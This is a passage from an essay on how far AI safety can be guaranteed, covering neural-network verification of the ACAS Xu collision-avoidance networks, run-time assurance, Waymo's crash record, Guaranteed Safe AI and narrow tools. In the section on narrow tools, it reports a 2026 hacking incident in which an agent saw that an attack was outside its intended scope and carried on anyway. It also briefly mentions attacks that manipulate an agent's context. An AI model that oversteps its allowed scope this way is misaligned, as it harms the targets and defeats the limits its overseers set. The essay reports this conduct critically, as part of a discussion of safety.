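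Engineers had tested an earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every possible input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described a program that can account for all of them. It searches for an input that violates a given property. The program treats each ReLU's input and output as separate numbers, temporarily lets them be inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one by one. If the same ReLU keeps needing repair, the program splits the problem into one case where that ReLU is on and another where it is off. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property. In the worst case, 300 ReLUs would produce 2^300 cases, but in practice splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest.

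Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one, for a total of 171 checks. The property held in 130 checks and failed in 36, and the program ran out of time on five. They showed, for example, that none of the 42 networks checked ever outputs "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Thirty-five of the failures involved the same property, and the researchers later judged that behaviour acceptable. The other failure was a real fault, an input for which the network's advice contradicted the table.

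The program rounds its arithmetic, so its proofs are not completely rigorous. A more serious gap is that the ten properties concern only the advice. They don't establish that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) included this motion in its analysis and proved two simplified systems safe. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, also included it when they analysed the prototype networks. They found that the networks could allow a collision even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight.

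The networks passed most of their checks but were unsafe at the task they were built for. Mathematical analysis revealed the fault, which was possible because a few equations describe how two aircraft move.

### Verification in 2026

Such methods have improved considerably. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 programs in an annual competition. The ACAS Xu test now has 186 checks, and three of the programs settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The property being checked held in 139 cases and failed in 47. In 2017, proving the first property took an average of more than two and a half hours per network. Some of the 2026 programs finished many of the checks in a few seconds, though partly because they ran on faster hardware.

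The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did less well on some other networks:

| What the network does | Parameters | Checks settled |
|---|---|---|
| Gives ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicts when an aircraft part will wear out | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Recognises objects in large photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Sorts small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
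| Sorts small pictures, using a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The difficulty of a check depends on more than the network's size. Some checks on the largest network allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are tiny but use more complicated arithmetic than ReLUs. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks. However, the organisers of that test had removed most of the cases where the property fails, so it would not reliably expose a program that reports proofs of false properties. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

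Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then tends to be worse at its job. The competition includes networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, and verifiers try to prove that changing every pixel slightly never changes the answer. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these pictures correctly. A network trained for changes of up to 2 parts in 255 classified 83.5% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was both correct and stable for 66%. For a network trained for changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

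The test closest to chatbots concerns small networks that recognise certain kinds of question, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the check covers every point in a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a question. The best programs proved that the small network answers correctly throughout the box in 418 cases, and found errors in the other 662. A successful proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, or the language model itself.

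These results refute the claim that no learned system can have a guarantee. But they don't help with a large language model, because it may have a thousand times as many parameters as the largest network in the table, and because nobody can write down the property that matters most for it.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can sometimes avoid verifying the learned part at all. In run-time assurance, a learned controller normally operates the system while a simple program monitors it. If the system gets too close to a safety boundary, the program switches control to a second controller that is simple enough to check thoroughly. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described an influential version in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

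Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at speed v. A monitor checks the distance every t seconds, the car can accelerate at up to a, and the emergency brakes slow it at b. The monitor has to brake whenever the distance is less than

vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the furthest the car could travel before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance from the highest speed it could have reached by then. At 20 metres per second, with ten checks a second, a = 3 and b = 5, the total is about 43 metres. If these figures are right, the car will stop in time whatever the learned controller does. Engineers could give the controller a thousand new manoeuvres without changing the result, as long as none made the car accelerate faster. In this case, the means of preventing harm do not have to grow with the system's capability.

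But the figures have to be right. On ice, b might be only 1, and the car would need about 208 metres to stop. A monitor set for a dry road would brake about 165 metres too late, while one always set for ice would make the car useless in a city. So engineers have to know where the boundary is, and the monitor has to measure how far the car is from it.

Run-time assurance also needs a safe fallback. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Some F-16 fighters have a system that takes over from the pilot when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system has saved several pilots. It works because maps show where the ground is and climbing away from it is nearly always safe.

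A general assistant usually has no measurable boundary, and it may have no safe fallback either, because stopping can do damage. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave two incomplete copies. For such systems, run-time assurance works only for the parts of the job with clear limits, such as how much money the agent may spend.

### Waymo's record and the freeways

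Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, provides the best measurements of a learned system in a restricted domain. Its cars carry passengers only in areas the company has chosen and prepared for. Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

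Waymo's researchers described the method for this comparison in earlier papers. For Waymo's cars, they count the crashes that the company has to report to US regulators, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, they use police records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities, adjusted to match the areas where Waymo's cars operate. They also raise the human figure because people don't report every crash to the police. If 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, as the earlier papers assumed, removing this correction would lower an 82% reduction to about 74%, which wouldn't change the conclusion.

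The company made the comparison itself, and nobody randomly assigned trips to its cars and to human drivers. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so an alert person in a new car would presumably do better than that average. 270 million miles is also too few to conclude much about deaths, since human drivers would have had only about three over that distance at the US average of a little over one per 100 million miles. Even so, a reduction this large is good evidence that a learned system can meet the comparative standard of safety, at least for injuries. The cars do not meet Yampolskiy's standard, because they still crash.

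On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered an area closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

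Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets, and the good record is much weaker evidence of safety on freeways. The fallback also works less well there. A car that can't handle a situation can often stop at the side of a city street without much danger, but stopping in a freeway lane may cause a crash. Anyone who extends an operating domain has to check that the fallback still works in the new part.

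The closure also shows why a boundary on a map isn't enough. The same stretch of freeway can be open in the morning and closed at night, so a car has to detect that it is leaving its domain. To do this, it may depend on the same learned perception whose errors the boundary was supposed to protect people from. Several cars made the mistake, which fits the warning that copies of one system share their faults.

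But limiting the domain did work as a remedy. California could withdraw one permission without stopping the whole service, and the cars could return to the streets where they had a long driving record.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. For ACAS Xu, the world model would be the equations of motion for the two aircraft, and the specification would be a minimum distance between them. The world model can include uncertainty, in which case the proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

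This approach avoids the theorems on general verifiers, because developers can reject any system they can't prove safe. The main objection is that it shifts most of the difficulty to building the world model. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that nobody can model the world well enough for proofs about the dangers people worry about most. If a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million when the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something vital, the proof guarantees only that the total chance is no more than about 1%. A better verifier would not lower that figure.

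Some omissions from a world model would be impossible to foresee. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a medicine binds to a protein. The work seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction, which makes the same knowledge dangerous. No world model built before the pathogen appeared could have included it.

Supporters can answer that a world model may be cautious and leave open anything its developers are unsure about. Operators could also monitor the system in use and switch to a fallback when events depart from the model. Both measures are sensible, but a model that leaves too much open will not support a useful proof, and monitoring helps only if it detects the departure before harm occurs.

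Since 2024 the verifier has become the easier part. AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, and they can also help write verification software. Bak and a colleague used Anthropic's Claude to build Vibecheck, the program that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. Specifications have improved too, as a new standard format lets researchers state properties that relate several networks to each other.

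The main obstacle is still modelling the world accurately. One of the competition's tests is to determine whether a learned controller keeps a small drone stable. To make this easier to check, the test's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The two best programs settled all 80 checks, but their proofs apply to the approximation, and a real drone might behave differently. This concern is far greater for a system that advises governments or runs a company than for a small drone.

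Guaranteed Safe AI could therefore provide strong guarantees where good models already exist, as they do for some machines and electricity networks. Its supporters have to concede that every guarantee is relative to a model. That is much of what Großmann means when he says that alignment can't be guaranteed in open-ended use.

### Building only narrow tools

Yampolskiy would restrict what people build. In his September 2026 interview with The Great Simplification, he said that the developers of a flight-scheduling tool can list what might go wrong, such as a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive, and test for it. He sees no way to guarantee that a system that discovers new physics won't invent something harmful. He would like people to build narrow systems, even superhuman ones, to cure particular diseases, and he would permanently ban general superintelligence. He thinks this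 approach would provide all the economic benefits.

"Narrow" can mean several things. Gumbau Mezquita uses the word for systems whose logic is too weak to express the arithmetic of whole numbers, which makes it possible in principle to decide every question that can be stated in that logic. The ACAS Xu networks fit this description because each performs a fixed amount of simple arithmetic. A flight-booking tool written in an ordinary programming language may not fit it, even though the tool does only one job. That tool is safe because it can do little besides book flights.

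A narrow tool can also be dangerous if people misuse it. In 2022 scientists at a small American drug company reported that they had changed a program for finding medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. The program had no plans of its own and couldn't make anything, but its narrowness didn't limit what people could do with its results.

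Another difficulty is that people want general systems for their freedom. Much of a general system's value comes from tasks nobody could have listed in advance, as in Byrnes's example of Amazon. A customer who could list every task could buy a tool for each instead. Anyone who defends general systems on these grounds has to accept that no guarantee covers the unlisted tasks.

One compromise is to let a system think about anything but act only in approved ways, with something outside the system enforcing the limit. Großmann cites METR's investigation of a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because the task seemed impossible otherwise and other agents were doing the same. Enforced limits also have drawbacks. Großmann cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian,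 who study attacks that manipulate the context in which an agent acts. They argue that fixed rules either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests.

People can also combine narrow tools into a much less narrow system. Checking 20 tools individually takes only 20 checks, but there are 6,840 ways to use three different ones in sequence and about 670 billion ways to use ten. The combination stays narrow if an ordinary program always calls the tools in the same order, but if a general model chooses what to call next, the result is a general system with whatever powers the tools provide. Advice to build only narrow tools therefore has to cover how people connect them, which is harder to police than what a few large companies train.

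Finally, competition encourages companies to give AI systems wider permissions. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that can act will outcompete those that only advise, because they are faster and can learn from what they do. Suppose a company saves $10 per task by no longer having a person approve an agent's actions, but each task then carries an added 1 in 10,000 chance of a $200,000 loss. The added expected loss is $20 per task, which is more than the saving. But if other people bear three-quarters of the loss, the company's share is only $5 per task, so it still profits from removing the check.

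Yampolskiy recognises this problem. He said in the interview that not building something is easy, but that each laboratory expects others to replace it if it stops alone. He therefore wants the United States and China to put pressure on all the leading laboratories at once. His argument has now become a forecast that, although useful and reasonably safe systems are possible, people will not confine themselves to them.

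Law can change that forecast. If the company in the example were liable for the whole $20, it would keep the human check. California could restrict Waymo because the cars need the state's permission and make their mistakes on public roads. But when a company gives an agent more access to its own computers, outsiders may learn of it only after something has gone wrong.
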